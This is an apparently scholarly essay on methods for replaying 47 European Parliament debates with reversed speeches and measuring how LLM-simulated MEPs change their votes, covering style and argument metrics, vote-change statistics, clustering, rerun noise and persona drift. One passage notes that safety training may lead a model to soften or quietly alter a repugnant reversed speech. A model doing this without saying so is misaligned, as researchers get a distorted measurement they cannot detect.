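Reversing only the favourable speeches is a much harsher test, and it always pushes towards a vote against the proposal. But hardly any real debate is so one-sided, and a vote might change because the supporting case has disappeared rather than because the opposing case is convincing. Reversing one speech at a time would show which speech matters, but it would take many more runs. Reversing every speech, as Kreutner and colleagues did, is better suited to checking whether lopsided speeches affect votes than to measuring how well a persona withstands opposition.

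Llama3-70B both wrote the speeches and voted on them, which adds another uncertainty. A model may respond unusually well to text in its own style, or make the same mistake when it labels a speech and when it later reads the reversed version. Kreutner and colleagues also had other models vote on reversed speeches, but Llama3-8B comes from the same family and the Qwen models voted without personas. A better design would use two unrelated models and test all four combinations of writer and voter. If more votes change when a model reads its own speeches, style is part of the explanation.

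Human experts could write the objections that real opponents would raise, but commissioning about 300 speeches would be expensive. The experts would also bring in outside knowledge, which the prompt tried to exclude. One compromise is to have experts write speeches for a few proposals, then compare the resulting vote changes with those from machine-written versions.

Feedback can also improve machine-written counterfactuals. Older methods often changed only some of the relevant details, so the label stayed the same, or made edits that did not fit the context. *iFlip* (2026) addresses both faults by revising the text over several rounds. Human raters and a language model judge both preferred the texts revised this way. In a debate replay, the feedback should come from a model that doesn't vote. Revising each speech until the voting model changed its vote would select for speeches that sway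 that model, which would inflate the vote-change rate.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) favours counterfactuals that keep the original's surface form but change the label, because they test where a model's decision changes. Close edits to a speech would also keep its length roughly constant, but they carry a risk in political text because models sometimes judge a speech by its keywords.

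### Checking whether a speech still sounds like its party

Style is hard to judge by eye across 300 speeches. *ParliaBench* (Koniaris, Tsipi and Tsanakas, 2025) introduces automatic measures for machine-written parliamentary speeches, developed using about 448,000 real ones from the UK Parliament. Each speech is converted into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and the embeddings of each party's real speeches are averaged. The Party Alignment score is the similarity between a new speech's embedding and its party's average, with values near 1 indicating a close match.

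A second score, Political Spectrum Alignment, places political orientations on a scale from −6 (far left) to +6 (far right). It finds the orientation whose average is most similar to the speech, then reduces the score if that is not the expected one:

score = similarity × (1 − distance ÷ 12)

For example, suppose a speech that should sound centrist (0) is closest to the far right (+6), with a similarity of 0.8. Its score is 0.8 × (1 − 6/12) = 0.4.

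Researchers could calculate the same averages for the European groups and score each speech before and after its reversal. Ideally, a reversed ECR speech would sound like an ECR member who has reached the opposite conclusion. If it sounds like a Socialist, the replay has also changed who seems to be speaking. The scores alone can't show whether this has happened, because embeddings reflect content as well as style. A speech may score lower only because the party rarely takes that position. The scores would be most useful for choosing which speeches a person should read.

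Koniaris and colleagues also found that training five models on real parliamentary speeches improved the spectrum score for all five and the party score for four. Llama3-70B had no such training when it wrote the reversed speeches, so the speeches' style may differ from that of real MEPs. Perplexity, another of the benchmark's measures, captures how predictable a text is to a language model and could help quantify the contrast between the roughly translated originals and the fluent reversals. Researchers could reduce that contrast by having the model rewrite the originals without changing their stance.

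Koniaris and colleagues used a language model unrelated to the ones that wrote the speeches to judge qualities such as authenticity and political appropriateness. They did not validate any of the scores with human raters, and their measures did not cover argument structure or factual accuracy.

### Checking the arguments themselves

A method for evaluating debate summaries comes closer to filling that gap. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) represent a debate as a network in which each provision of a proposal and each argument from the speeches is a point. Links show which arguments support or attack a provision or another argument.

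Every provision starts with a strength of 0.5 and every argument with 0.2. Two supporting arguments of strength 0.2 combine to 0.2 + 0.2 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.36, and attacks combine in the same way. When support is stronger than attack, the provision's strength rises by the difference between them multiplied by its distance from 1. With two supporting arguments and one attack, the result is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.36 − 0.20) = 0.58. With two attacks and one supporting argument, it is 0.42.

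These two results lie equally far from 0.5, which suggests a test for reversed debates. Cunningham and colleagues want a summary to keep each provision on the same side of 0.5 and close to its original strength. A full reversal should instead put the provision the same distance from 0.5 on the other side. If a provision goes from 0.58 to 0.49 instead of 0.42, the replay has changed the balance, but only weakly.

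Their experiment also shows why simpler text comparisons are not enough. They had two Claude models, Sonnet and the smaller Haiku, summarise European Parliament debates from the 2000s. In two sampled debates, a standard measure of similarity in meaning scored all the summaries between 0.82 and 0.84. Yet the summaries kept only 19% to 53% of provisions on the correct side of the balance. One provision, on continuing a programme of better regulation, had a strength of 0.47 in the real debate, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's, which had reduced the opposition to a single argument.

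Cunningham and colleagues propose two further measures that would suit the rewriting prompt. Precision is the share of arguments in the new text that also appear in the original. Recall is the share of arguments in the original that also appear in the new text. In the repair speech, the invented claim about small firms would lower precision, and the missing passage on spare parts would lower recall. Both measures need a reliable way to match arguments between texts, which the researchers leave to future work. For reversed speeches, the method would also have to match each argument to its reversed version.

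The method depends on classifying the links correctly, which people find difficult. Pairs of experts in EU politics agreed on 76.6% of the links, with kappas from 0.30 to 0.54 depending on the topic. The volunteers who judged only the overall stance of a speech reached 0.800. Haiku, which built the networks for the experiment, classified 68% of links correctly. Many contested provisions also have strengths close to 0.5, so a few misclassified links can move them across that threshold. A provision's strength reflects how many arguments support or attack it and how they connect, not how persuasive a listener would find them. Measuring persuasiveness would require people to compare original and reversed speeches without knowing which is which.

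### Harmful speeches and false attribution

Reversing a speech can produce content that no one in the chamber would defend. Kreutner and colleagues warn that a speech in favour of banning products made with forced labour can become one that presents forced labour as the economically responsible choice. Their 47 proposals include such a ban, along with laws on human trafficking and violence against women.

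Safety training can also distort the measurement on these topics. A model may soften a repugnant speech or object to the procedure rather than the aim. The speech might still pass a stance check but give the personas little reason to change their votes. Researchers should check more than one speech on such topics, and could ask the model to oppose a law's cost or enforcement instead of its purpose.

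The other danger is false attribution. Kreutner and colleagues fear that people could use invented speeches to spread false information about politicians' positions, or rewrite whole debates to distract from the real arguments. They cite a finding that people often perceive a model's impersonations of public figures as more authentic than the figures' real answers.

Removing names gives limited protection. Readers can trace the repair speech to a likely speaker from its wording alone. The reversed version is in the first person and opens by addressing the same "Mrs. President", so someone could copy it without its context and present it as Mazurek's opposition to a law she publicly supported. Koniaris and colleagues require users of their generated speeches to identify them clearly as AI-made. In a published replay, that notice is safest inside the text of each speech, where it is more likely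 to be copied with the speech than a label in a separate column would be.

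## Calculating how often votes change

The model votes as each persona twice on every proposal, once with the real speeches and once with the reversed ones. Researchers can summarise these pairs of votes in several ways, which may produce very different figures.

### One set of votes, several rates

In an invented example, 100 personas vote on one proposal. With the real speeches, 80 vote FOR and 20 vote AGAINST. In the replay, 15 move from FOR to AGAINST and 5 move the other way, which leaves 70 FOR and 30 AGAINST.

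Let *N* be the number of personas, *F* and *A* the numbers that first voted FOR and AGAINST, *FA* the number that changed from FOR to AGAINST, and *AF* the number that changed from AGAINST to FOR.

| Measure | Formula | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Gross vote-change rate | (*FA* + *AF*) ÷ *N* | 20% |
| FOR-to-AGAINST rate | *FA* ÷ *N* | 15% |
| AGAINST-to-FOR rate | *AF* ÷ *N* | 5% |
| Change rate among those who first voted FOR | *FA* ÷ *F* | 18.75% |
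| Change rate among those who first voted AGAINST | *AF* ÷ *A* | 25% |
| Net shift | (*AF* − *FA*) ÷ *N* | −10 points |

The gross rate counts every change. The net shift is the change in the share voting FOR, so changes in opposite directions cancel. If ten personas had moved each way, the net shift would be zero and the gross rate would still be 20%. Vote totals show only the net shift. For example, a drop from 80 votes FOR before the replay to 70 after it is consistent with any gross rate from 10% to 50%.

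The conditional rates (the fourth and fifth rows) can give the opposite impression from the directional rates. Three times as many votes moved away from FOR as towards it, but four times as many personas had started at FOR as at AGAINST, so an AGAINST voter was more likely to change than a FOR voter. Conditional rates can also be based on very few votes. With 20 AGAINST voters, each change moves the rate by five points, and a group such as S&D, whose personas nearly always vote FOR, may have hardly any AGAINST voters.

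Researchers should therefore say what they are dividing by. Kreutner and colleagues give directional percentages for Llama3-8B without stating the denominator. One of their figures for ECR is 5.085%, which for a group with 68 seats can only be 3/59. Since 57 ECR members voted on the repair law, 59 looks like the group's full turnout on one proposal. The percentages are therefore probably shares of all of a group's votes.

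Another useful split is by whether the first vote was right. *Are You Sure?* (2023), an experiment in which researchers challenged a model's answers, calculates one change rate for answers that were correct at first and another for those that were wrong. A replay can likewise separate first votes that matched the MEP's real vote from those that did not. If most changes come from the second group, the replay has mainly changed votes that the simulation had already got wrong.

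### Adding abstentions

With three possible votes, a persona can change its vote in six ways, and the results need a three-by-three table. In the invented example, suppose 4 of the 15 personas that switch from FOR abstain instead of voting AGAINST.

| Original vote | Replay: FOR | Replay: AGAINST | Replay: ABSTENTION | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOR | 65 | 11 | 4 | 80 |
| AGAINST | 5 | 15 | 0 | 20 |
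| ABSTENTION | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 70 | 26 | 4 | 100 |

The unchanged votes lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The gross rate is everything else:

gross rate = 1 − (65 + 15 + 0) ÷ 100 = 20%

The gross rate and the net shift in FOR votes are the same as before, but AGAINST gains 6 points instead of 10. Abstentions normally don't count towards the result, so support in the chamber would fall from 80% to about 73% (70 ÷ 96) rather than to 70%.

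A move from FOR to ABSTENTION is arguably a smaller change than a move from FOR to AGAINST, but any rule for weighting the two, such as counting the first as half a change, is arbitrary. Publishing the full table lets readers apply their own weights. The abstention row and column will be nearly empty for Llama3-70B, which almost never abstained, but they matter more for models such as Qwen-7B.

### Averaging over many proposals

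Replaying 47 debates produces 47 such tables. Kreutner and colleagues summarise theirs by calculating the percentage of votes that changed on each proposal and reporting the median for each group. A median is useful when a few extreme proposals would distort the mean, but it can also hide a large effect.

Suppose that no votes change on 24 of the 47 proposals and 40% change on each of the other 23. The median is the 24th-lowest value, which is 0%. The mean is (24 × 0% + 23 × 40%) ÷ 47, or about 19.6%. If 40% of votes changed on one more proposal, the median would jump to 40%, while the mean would rise by less than one percentage point.

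A median of zero for a group means only that its personas didn't change their votes on at least 24 of the 47 proposals, and there could be large changes on the rest. Medians also can't be combined into an overall rate, and a simple average across groups would give the 59 members of ID as much weight as the 177 members of the EPP. Reporting the mean, the median and a plot of all 47 values would avoid these problems.

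### Testing whether the shift could be chance

In the invented example, 15 votes moved one way and 5 the other. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, estimates how easily such an imbalance could arise if each changed vote were equally likely to go in either direction:

χ² = (*FA* − *AF*)² ÷ (*FA* + *AF*) = 10² ÷ 20 = 5.0

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Here the p-value, the probability of an imbalance at least this large by chance, is about 0.025. The calculation excludes the 80 personas whose votes did not change.

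The test has several versions. The exact version uses the binomial distribution, as for coin tosses, and gives a p-value of 0.041 for the same votes. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. The exact version was too conservative and often missed real effects in further tests. A modified version called mid-p, which gives 0.027 here, never exceeded the 5% rate of false alarms and was almost as sensitive as the standard test. The standard test exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but its highest rate was 5.4%.

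McNemar's test measures the net shift in votes, not the gross rate of change. If equal numbers of personas switch from yes to no and from no to yes, the test statistic is zero, whether ten switch each way or a hundred. The test handles only two categories, so when abstentions matter, the Stuart–Maxwell test extends it to a three-by-three table of yes, no and abstain.

### Why 100 personas are not 100 independent legislators

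A larger problem is that McNemar's test treats each persona as independent evidence, even though all the personas run on the same model and receive the same speeches. One reversed speech can change dozens of personas' votes at once if it happens to contain an argument that strongly influences the model, while a weak speech may change none.

The test is a reasonable way to check whether these particular speeches shifted this particular model's votes, because the model samples its words separately for each persona. But it is misleading as evidence about whether reversed speeches shift votes in general. All 100 personas reacted to a single debate, so they are closer to one observation than to 100.

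In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) measured how often such tests find differences that don't exist. They had models play shoppers and asked whether they would buy a product that a customer described. In one check, they split 50 paraphrases of the same wish to buy sneakers into two sets and tested whether the shoppers preferred one set. Both sets described the same product, so a sound test at the 5% level should have found a preference about 5% of the time. With a 14-billion-parameter Mistral model and five paraphrases per set, the rate for the sign test, which is closely related to McNemar's, rose from 20% of samples with 10 personas to 59% with 50.

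Their alternative averages the difference over all the personas for each wording, then compares the overall average with those produced by randomly flipping the signs of these differences. It gave false alarms in 4% and 7% of the same samples. Researchers could do the same with the net shift on each proposal in a debate replay, but the method needs a reasonable number of proposals. Five proposals allow only 32 patterns of signs, so even if all five shifted in the same direction, the p-value could not fall below 2 ÷ 32, or about 6%.

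A formula used in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows how quickly shared influences reduce the amount of evidence:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ICC*

Here *m* is the average number of observations in a cluster, and *ICC* (intra-cluster correlation) measures how similar observations in the same cluster are, with 0 meaning no more alike than any others. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent ones. The European Parliament data have about 590 votes per proposal. If the correlation were only 0.05, the design effect would be about 30, and the 27,770 votes would be equivalent to roughly 900 independent ones. The 0.05 is an illustration, since the correlation in the actual replay is unknown. In a comparison of models on exam questions, *Resolution Diagnostics* found that a correlation below 0.04 produced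 a design effect of 31.5, because the subjects averaged about 860 questions each.

### Resampling proposals

To allow for this, researchers can calculate uncertainty from the differences between proposals. One way is a cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw 47 proposals at random from the original 47, allowing repeats. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For each proposal drawn, keep all its personas and both of their votes.
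3. Calculate the vote-change rate for this new sample.
4. Repeat the process about 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

*evalci* (2026) describes a free software library that includes this procedure. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of how well models propose research ideas, resampling 200 groups of six related comparisons widened the confidence intervals by 11% to 27% compared with resampling the comparisons one by one. The intervals could widen much more with 590 votes in each group.

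A formula can do a similar job. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For the vote-change rate, the formula becomes:

SE = (1 ÷ *N*) × √( Σ (changed votes − expected changes)² )

The sum runs over proposals, and *N* is now the total number of votes. The expected number of changes on a proposal is its number of votes times the overall vote-change rate. In the example with 23 proposals at 40% and 24 at zero, assume 590 votes per proposal. Treating votes as independent gives a standard error of 0.24 percentage points and a 95% interval from 19.1% to 20.0%. The clustered formula gives a standard error of 2.9 points and an interval twelve times as wide, from about 14% to 25%. Miller found smaller but still considerable differences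 in real tests. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

Even these wider intervals may be too narrow with only 47 proposals. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated test results with a known true score and counted how often each method's interval contained it. When the questions came in groups, neither the clustered formula nor the bootstrap was reliable in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate, varying around an overall rate, produced intervals that contained the true score as often as intended at every sample size. The same model would suit a replay, with a separate vote-change rate for each proposal.

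No method can estimate how much results vary within a category from a single proposal. The sample has only one proposal from the employment committee, so a bootstrap of that category would draw the same debate every time and produce an interval of zero width, which would wrongly suggest perfect certainty. Two of the 47 proposals are resolutions on Hungary and the rule of law, and personas may react to them in much the same way, so the sample may contain slightly fewer than 47 independent proposals.

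Extra computing time is therefore best used to add debates, or several versions of each reversed speech, before adding personas or repeated runs. Helm and Priebe tested 50 personas on the 14-billion-parameter Mistral model for a real preference between sneakers and boots. They detected it in every sample with 20 wordings and 5 repeats, but in only 49% of samples with 5 wordings and 20 repeats, which took the same number of prompts.

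Simulating more votes does not bring the estimate closer to how often human legislators would change their votes. In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) give the example of a question that 40% of people would answer correctly but 60% of simulated people do. As the simulated sample grows, the confidence interval narrows around 60% and soon excludes the true value of 40%. They correct for this by comparing simulated and human answers to similar questions. A replayed debate has no human votes to use for such a comparison, because no parliament has voted after hearing the reversed speeches.

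### How many votes change when nothing changes

Resampling shows how uncertain the vote-change rate is, but it does not remove rerun noise. This noise adds to the gross rate because every difference counts as a change, so even a replay with the original speeches would produce a gross rate above zero. The net shift is less affected because noise in one direction tends to cancel noise in the other.

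Kreutner and colleagues report that their models gave a persona the same vote in all three runs in 87.1% of cases, which they describe as robust. That leaves 12.9% of cases with at least one different vote. Suppose these all split two to one, for example FOR, FOR, AGAINST. Three runs form three pairs, and two of the three pairs disagree. The chance that two randomly chosen runs disagree is then:

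12.9% × 2/3 = 8.6%

The figure would be higher, though never above 12.9%, if some cases produced all three possible votes, because every pair in those cases would disagree. Since the Llama models rarely abstain, 8.6% is probably close for them.

Subtracting 8.6 points from the replay's results would be wrong, because the 87.1% appears to be an average over four models, two kinds of persona and both answer formats. The replay with personas used only Llama3-70B, short attribute lists and votes without reasons, and its noise may be higher or lower than the average. Noise probably also differs between groups, because a persona that almost always votes FOR will rarely change its vote between runs. The amount of noise also depends on how researchers combine runs. If a persona votes FOR 80% of the time, two single runs disagree 32% of the time, but two majority votes, each taken over three runs,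 disagree only 19% of the time. Kreutner and colleagues do not explain how they combined the three runs when they counted changes.

Researchers still need to measure the noise in the same set-up as the replay, even with newer models. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) tested whether reordering the options in multiple-choice questions changes models' answers. In most of the closed models tested, which outsiders can use but not download, reordering changed answers about as often as asking the identical question again. Only one model, gpt-6-luna, clearly changed its answers more often after reordering. Without the repeated questions, the researchers could have mistaken noise for sensitivity to order.

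A fair correction needs repeated runs with both sets of speeches, because reversed speeches may make personas more or less certain. *a* and *b* are the probabilities that a persona votes FOR with the real and the reversed speeches. If it can only vote FOR or AGAINST, then:

- two runs with the real speeches disagree with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*)
- two runs with the reversed speeches disagree with probability 2*b*(1 − *b*)
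- one run of each kind disagrees with probability *a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)

Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves (*a* − *b*)². For a persona whose probability of voting FOR falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the gross rate is 42% and the average noise is 33%, which leaves 9 points, or 0.3². The correction removes the noise, but the remaining 9% is the square of the 30-point fall in probability, not the share of personas that the arguments persuaded.

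*Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) applied a similar correction to a system that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. When the researchers enlarged the collection, about 21% of the system's answers to a set of 400 questions changed in meaning. After they allowed for disagreement between repeated runs, about 10 percentage points remained. Nearly all of that came from 40 questions that the system answered consistently both before and after the change, but with different answers. A replay could use the same check. A persona that votes FOR in every run with the real speeches and AGAINST in every run with the reversed ones is much better evidence of an effect than one whose vote varies between runs with both sets of speeches.

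### Why equal effects can produce unequal vote changes

Even with the noise removed, the vote-change rate depends on how close each persona already was to changing its vote. Statisticians often measure movement between two options in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two options' probabilities, so log-odds of zero mean an even chance. The table shows three invented personas whose log-odds of voting FOR all fall by one unit in the replay.

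| Persona | Probability of FOR, real speeches | Probability of FOR, reversed speeches | Most likely vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm supporter | 0.95 | 0.87 | Stays FOR |
| Weak supporter | 0.60 | 0.36 | FOR to AGAINST |
| Opponent | 0.30 | 0.14 | Stays AGAINST |

On this scale, the arguments had the same effect on all three, but only the weak supporter changed its vote. A group with many weak supporters will therefore have a higher vote-change rate than a group of firm supporters, even if its personas are no more responsive to arguments.

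*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) compared models with compressed versions of themselves and found this pattern. An answer was more likely to change when the original model had given its top two options similar probabilities. Wrong answers tended to have smaller gaps between those probabilities than correct ones, and changed at least twice as often. The same arithmetic applies to anything that shifts the probabilities, including a change in the arguments. It may be relevant to ECR and ID, whose votes the simulation predicted least accurately. If their personas also start with smaller gaps, they would change more votes without being easier to persuade.

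Lowering the temperature does not solve the problem. At a temperature of zero, the weak supporter would vote FOR every time with the real speeches and AGAINST every time with the reversed ones, so a moderate shift would look like a complete reversal. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise, because it alters the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

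Reporting the probabilities along with the votes is better than reporting the votes alone. When the prompt asks for a vote without reasons, researchers with access to the model's internal scores can read the probability of FOR, AGAINST and ABSTENTION at the point where the vote appears. Miller notes that this removes the random variation from sampling one answer. It would be feasible for Kreutner and colleagues' experiment, because they used vote-only prompts for the replay with personas and anyone can download Llama3-70B. The researchers should also state the temperature, because a 0.60 chance at temperature 1 becomes about 0.66 at the study's setting of 0.6.

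If the model writes out reasons first, the probability of a FOR vote depends on those reasons, and researchers have to estimate it from repeated runs. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked models each of 300 subjective questions five times, took the most common answer as the model's position and calculated how much the answers varied. Five runs give only a rough estimate, since each one moves the share voting FOR by 20 points. They also reworded the questions and discarded those on which any model's position changed, which left 145. That suited their aim of finding stable positions, but a replay should keep its unstable personas, because removing them would exclude many of those closest to changing their votes and make the model look more resistant to arguments.

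Researchers could then report the average change in both the probability of FOR and its log-odds. Changes in probability are easier to relate to votes, while changes in log-odds allow fairer comparisons between personas with different starting points. However, log-odds can exaggerate changes near certainty. A fall in probability from 0.999 to 0.99 lowers the log-odds by more than two units, twice the weak supporter's change, yet the persona would still vote FOR 99 times out of 100.

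## What happened when 47 European Parliament debates were reversed

Kreutner and colleagues replayed the 47 debates with default models, which had no personas, and with two Llama models acting as the MEPs. The reversed speeches made the default Llama models less supportive of the proposals but had no effect on the default Qwen models. When the Llama models acted as MEPs, the groups at the edges of the political spectrum changed their votes far more than the centre-left did.

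### Replays without personas

| Default model | FOR votes, real speeches | FOR votes, reversed speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 43 of 47 | 32 of 47 |
| Llama3-8B | 46 of 47 | 38 of 47 |
| Qwen-72B | 43 of 47 | 43 of 47 |
| Qwen-7B | 39 of 47 | 39 of 47 |

These totals show only the net shift away from FOR, which is 11 proposals for Llama3-70B (23 percentage points) and eight for Llama3-8B (17 points). The number of changed votes could be higher. Llama3-70B originally supported all but four proposals, so at most four votes can have moved to FOR and at most 15 away from it, which means its vote changed on between 11 and 19 proposals. For Llama3-8B, the range is eight to ten.

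In the reversed debates, Llama3-70B still supported 68% of the proposals, although about 64% of the speeches now opposed them. Favourable speeches can't be the only reason it approves so many.

The Qwen result is harder to interpret, because a model that votes the same way whatever arguments the speeches contain may have a fixed position on each proposal or may hardly use the speeches. Kreutner and colleagues did not replay the debates with Qwen personas. Qwen-72B supported as many proposals by default as Llama3-70B did, so if personas far from the default are easy to sway, Qwen's far-right personas should change their votes too. Without that run, the differences between groups could be peculiar to Llama.

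### Why a small fall in accuracy can hide many changed votes

In the main replay with personas, Llama3-70B received the short attribute lists and voted without writing reasons. Its weighted F1 fell from 0.772 to 0.753. If everybody in the simulation had voted AGAINST, the score would have been about 0.05, so the personas did not just follow the new majority of speeches.

The replay also scored higher than every version of Llama3-8B that was given the real speeches, and the best of those versions reached 0.728. Kreutner and colleagues take this as a sign that the reversed speeches still convey what a proposal is about. It might equally show how much a large model can predict from a politician's party and the proposal's title. A run without any speeches would have shown which explanation is right.

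The number of votes that changed cannot be calculated from the two scores, because wrong votes that become correct offset correct votes that become wrong.

An invented simulation of 1,000 votes shows how large the difference can be. The actual votes are 770 FOR, 170 AGAINST and 60 abstentions, the same proportions as in the European Parliament data. With the real speeches, the model correctly predicts 716 of the FOR votes and 85 of the AGAINST votes. It never predicts an abstention, and assigns 40 of the abstainers to FOR and 20 to AGAINST. The table shows three possible replays.

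| | Simulated FOR votes | Weighted F1 | Votes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real speeches | 841 | 0.772 | |
| Replay A: only correct FOR votes change | 817 | 0.753 | 24 (2.4%) |
| Replay B: correct and wrong FOR votes change | 760 | 0.753 | 81 (8.1%) |
| Replay C: votes change in both directions | 760 | 0.753 | 149 (14.9%) |

In replay B, 52 correct votes become wrong, 17 wrong votes become correct, and 12 votes are wrong both times because the real MEPs abstained. Replay C ends with the same totals, but 34 votes move from AGAINST to FOR and are offset by further changes in the opposite direction.

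All three replays match the published scores, but replay A still has more FOR votes than the real parliament cast. Kreutner and colleagues found that the surplus of FOR votes became a slight surplus of AGAINST votes, so the true number of changes is probably closer to B or C than to A. The researchers did not publish an overall vote-change rate for Llama3-70B, so a more exact figure would require their data.

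### Which groups changed their votes

With Llama3-70B, simulated members of GUE/NGL, ECR and ID, as well as non-attached members, voted AGAINST much more often in the replay, while S&D, Renew and the Greens voted almost as before. Kreutner and colleagues call the increase significant, but they report statistical tests only for differences between prompt formats in the original simulation.

The published results give exact figures by group only for Llama3-8B, which wrote out reasons before voting. The last two columns of the table give the median percentage of votes that changed in each direction across the 47 proposals. The second column, the share of real votes that were FOR, is calculated from the scores for always voting FOR. If a group's real share of FOR votes is *p*, always voting FOR has a weighted F1 of *p* × 2*p* ÷ (1 + *p*). ECR's score is 0.283, so *p* is about 45%.

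| Group | Real votes FOR | Median change, AGAINST to FOR | Median change, FOR to AGAINST |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUE/NGL | 66% | 0% | 6.1% |
| S&D | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Greens/EFA | 84% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Renew | 93% | 0% | 2.2% |
| EPP | 84% | 0% | 4.8% |
| ECR | 45% | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| ID | 30% | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Non-attached | 57% | 4.3% | 12.1% |

Kreutner and colleagues do not state the denominators. ECR's 5.085% and the other unrounded figures look like shares of all of a group's votes. For example, ID's 14.894% equals 7/47. The fractions also suggest that each persona contributed one vote per proposal, not a separate vote for each of three runs.

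The denominator matters most for ID. If the figures are shares of all votes, and ID's personas voted FOR about as rarely as the real members, then the 14.9% that changed from FOR to AGAINST were about half of the FOR voters, while the 14.3% that changed the other way were only a fifth of the AGAINST voters. If the figures are shares of those who started on each side, FOR and AGAINST voters were about equally likely to change.

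The two medians for a group can't be added together, because they may come from different proposals. But if one proposal had both of ID's median values, 29% of the votes would have changed while the share voting FOR fell by less than one percentage point, so comparing only the totals would show almost no change.

The zeros in the third column are weak evidence that S&D personas hold their positions. These personas rarely vote AGAINST, so hardly any could have moved from AGAINST to FOR. The zero in the last column is stronger evidence, because nearly all of the personas could have moved away from FOR, and on at least 24 of the 47 proposals none did.

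### Differences between policy areas

Kreutner and colleagues also sorted the Llama3-70B results by the parliamentary committee responsible for each proposal. Personas from S&D, the Greens and GUE/NGL kept supporting proposals from the employment committee and the women's rights committee. Those from Renew, the EPP, ECR and ID were more likely to change their votes on these proposals.

The left-wing personas held firm even though the debates became more critical. The share of critical speeches probably rose by about 60 percentage points on employment and about 40 points on women's rights, where 72% of the original speeches were favourable.

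GUE/NGL personas changed their votes more often on foreign affairs, so a persona's responsiveness seems to depend on the subject as well as the party. That would make sense if the model has learned that left-wing politicians reliably support workers' and women's rights but has learned less clearly where they stand on aid to Ukraine.

These categories are very small, though. Employment has one proposal. Foreign affairs has two, the Ukraine Facility and a report on preparing the EU for enlargement. Women's rights has three, two of which also count towards the civil liberties committee's results. One unusually weak or strong set of reversed speeches could produce any of these differences.

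### The default-lean explanation

Kreutner and colleagues hypothesize that the groups differ because of the model's default lean, since counterarguments can shift a persona's basic position more easily when that position is far from the model's own. They acknowledge that their set-up has many confounding factors and call for more controlled research.

The hypothesis could mean that the persona fades and the model votes as it would have without one, or that the persona has little influence on the vote, so the speeches decide it. These readings predict different votes. With reversed speeches, the default Llama3-70B still voted FOR on 32 of the 47 proposals. If personas faded, votes would therefore usually move towards FOR. If personas had little influence, votes would follow the mostly critical speeches towards AGAINST.

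Llama3-70B's far-left and far-right personas both moved towards voting AGAINST. That fits the version of the default-lean explanation in which personas have only a weak hold on the model, but most of the outside evidence for that explanation is about personas fading.

### Evidence from simulated American debates

Kreutner and colleagues compare their result with an earlier experiment in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024), which used models now several generations old. Taubenfeld's team had a language model write life stories for 40 Republican and 40 Democratic agents, then had the agents debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Another agent, whose only instruction was "You are an American", represented the model's default position.

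Before the debate and after each round, every agent rated how serious the problem was on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers kept these ratings out of the conversation so they could not influence later answers. They ran each debate 40 times with different agents and averaged the ratings.

The partisans drifted towards the default agent, which barely changed its position. On every topic except illegal immigration, the default agent was closer to the Democrat, so the Republican's position changed much more. The partisans drifted the same way when the default agent was absent. Two Republicans debating each other also became more moderate, whereas people in like-minded groups often become more extreme.

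In the debates between two Republicans, the agents' views moved towards the default even though neither was supposed to argue the Democratic side. This result is important for interpreting the replay. It supports the idea that personas fade during a conversation, but does not show that opposing arguments have an unusually strong effect on them.

Taubenfeld and colleagues then changed the default agent. They asked a Republican agent 100 political questions, collected 20 answers to each and trained the Mistral 7B model on the resulting 2,000 examples. On racism, the default agent's final rating fell from 8.4 to between 5.1 and 1.9, depending on how many parameters the training could adjust. An additional training method lowered it to 0.4. When they repeated the debates with the original life stories, the partisan agents shifted in the same direction as the default agent.

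This is better evidence than a correlation between groups, because the researchers changed the model's default and left the persona descriptions alone. It doesn't completely isolate the cause, since training on Republican answers might also change how the model portrays Republicans and Democrats. Some versions also scored lower on general knowledge tests, and the largest adjustment reduced one score from 59.0 to 48.6. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a persona prompt replaces the model's own lean.

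*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) repeated the basic design with five newer models, including Llama 3.2, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 2.5. Each experiment consisted of ten debates of ten rounds, plus opening and closing statements. A separate model, rather than the agents themselves, scored each contribution from 1 (strong disagreement with a given position) to 7 (strong agreement).

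Republican agents again tended to move towards the neutral and Democratic agents, which mostly stayed where they were. The researchers also measured whether agents returned to their opening position at the end:

reversion ratio = (average score in the middle rounds − final score) ÷ (average score in the middle rounds − opening score)

A ratio of 1 means that an agent ended where it began, and a negative ratio means that it moved further from its starting position. When the agents knew they were making a closing statement, the average ratio was 0.43 for neutral agents, 0.09 for Democrats and −2.18 for Republicans. At that ratio, a Republican agent that opened at 6 and averaged 5.5 in the middle rounds would end at about 4.4. When an ordinary round replaced the closing statement, the Republican ratio was only −0.03.

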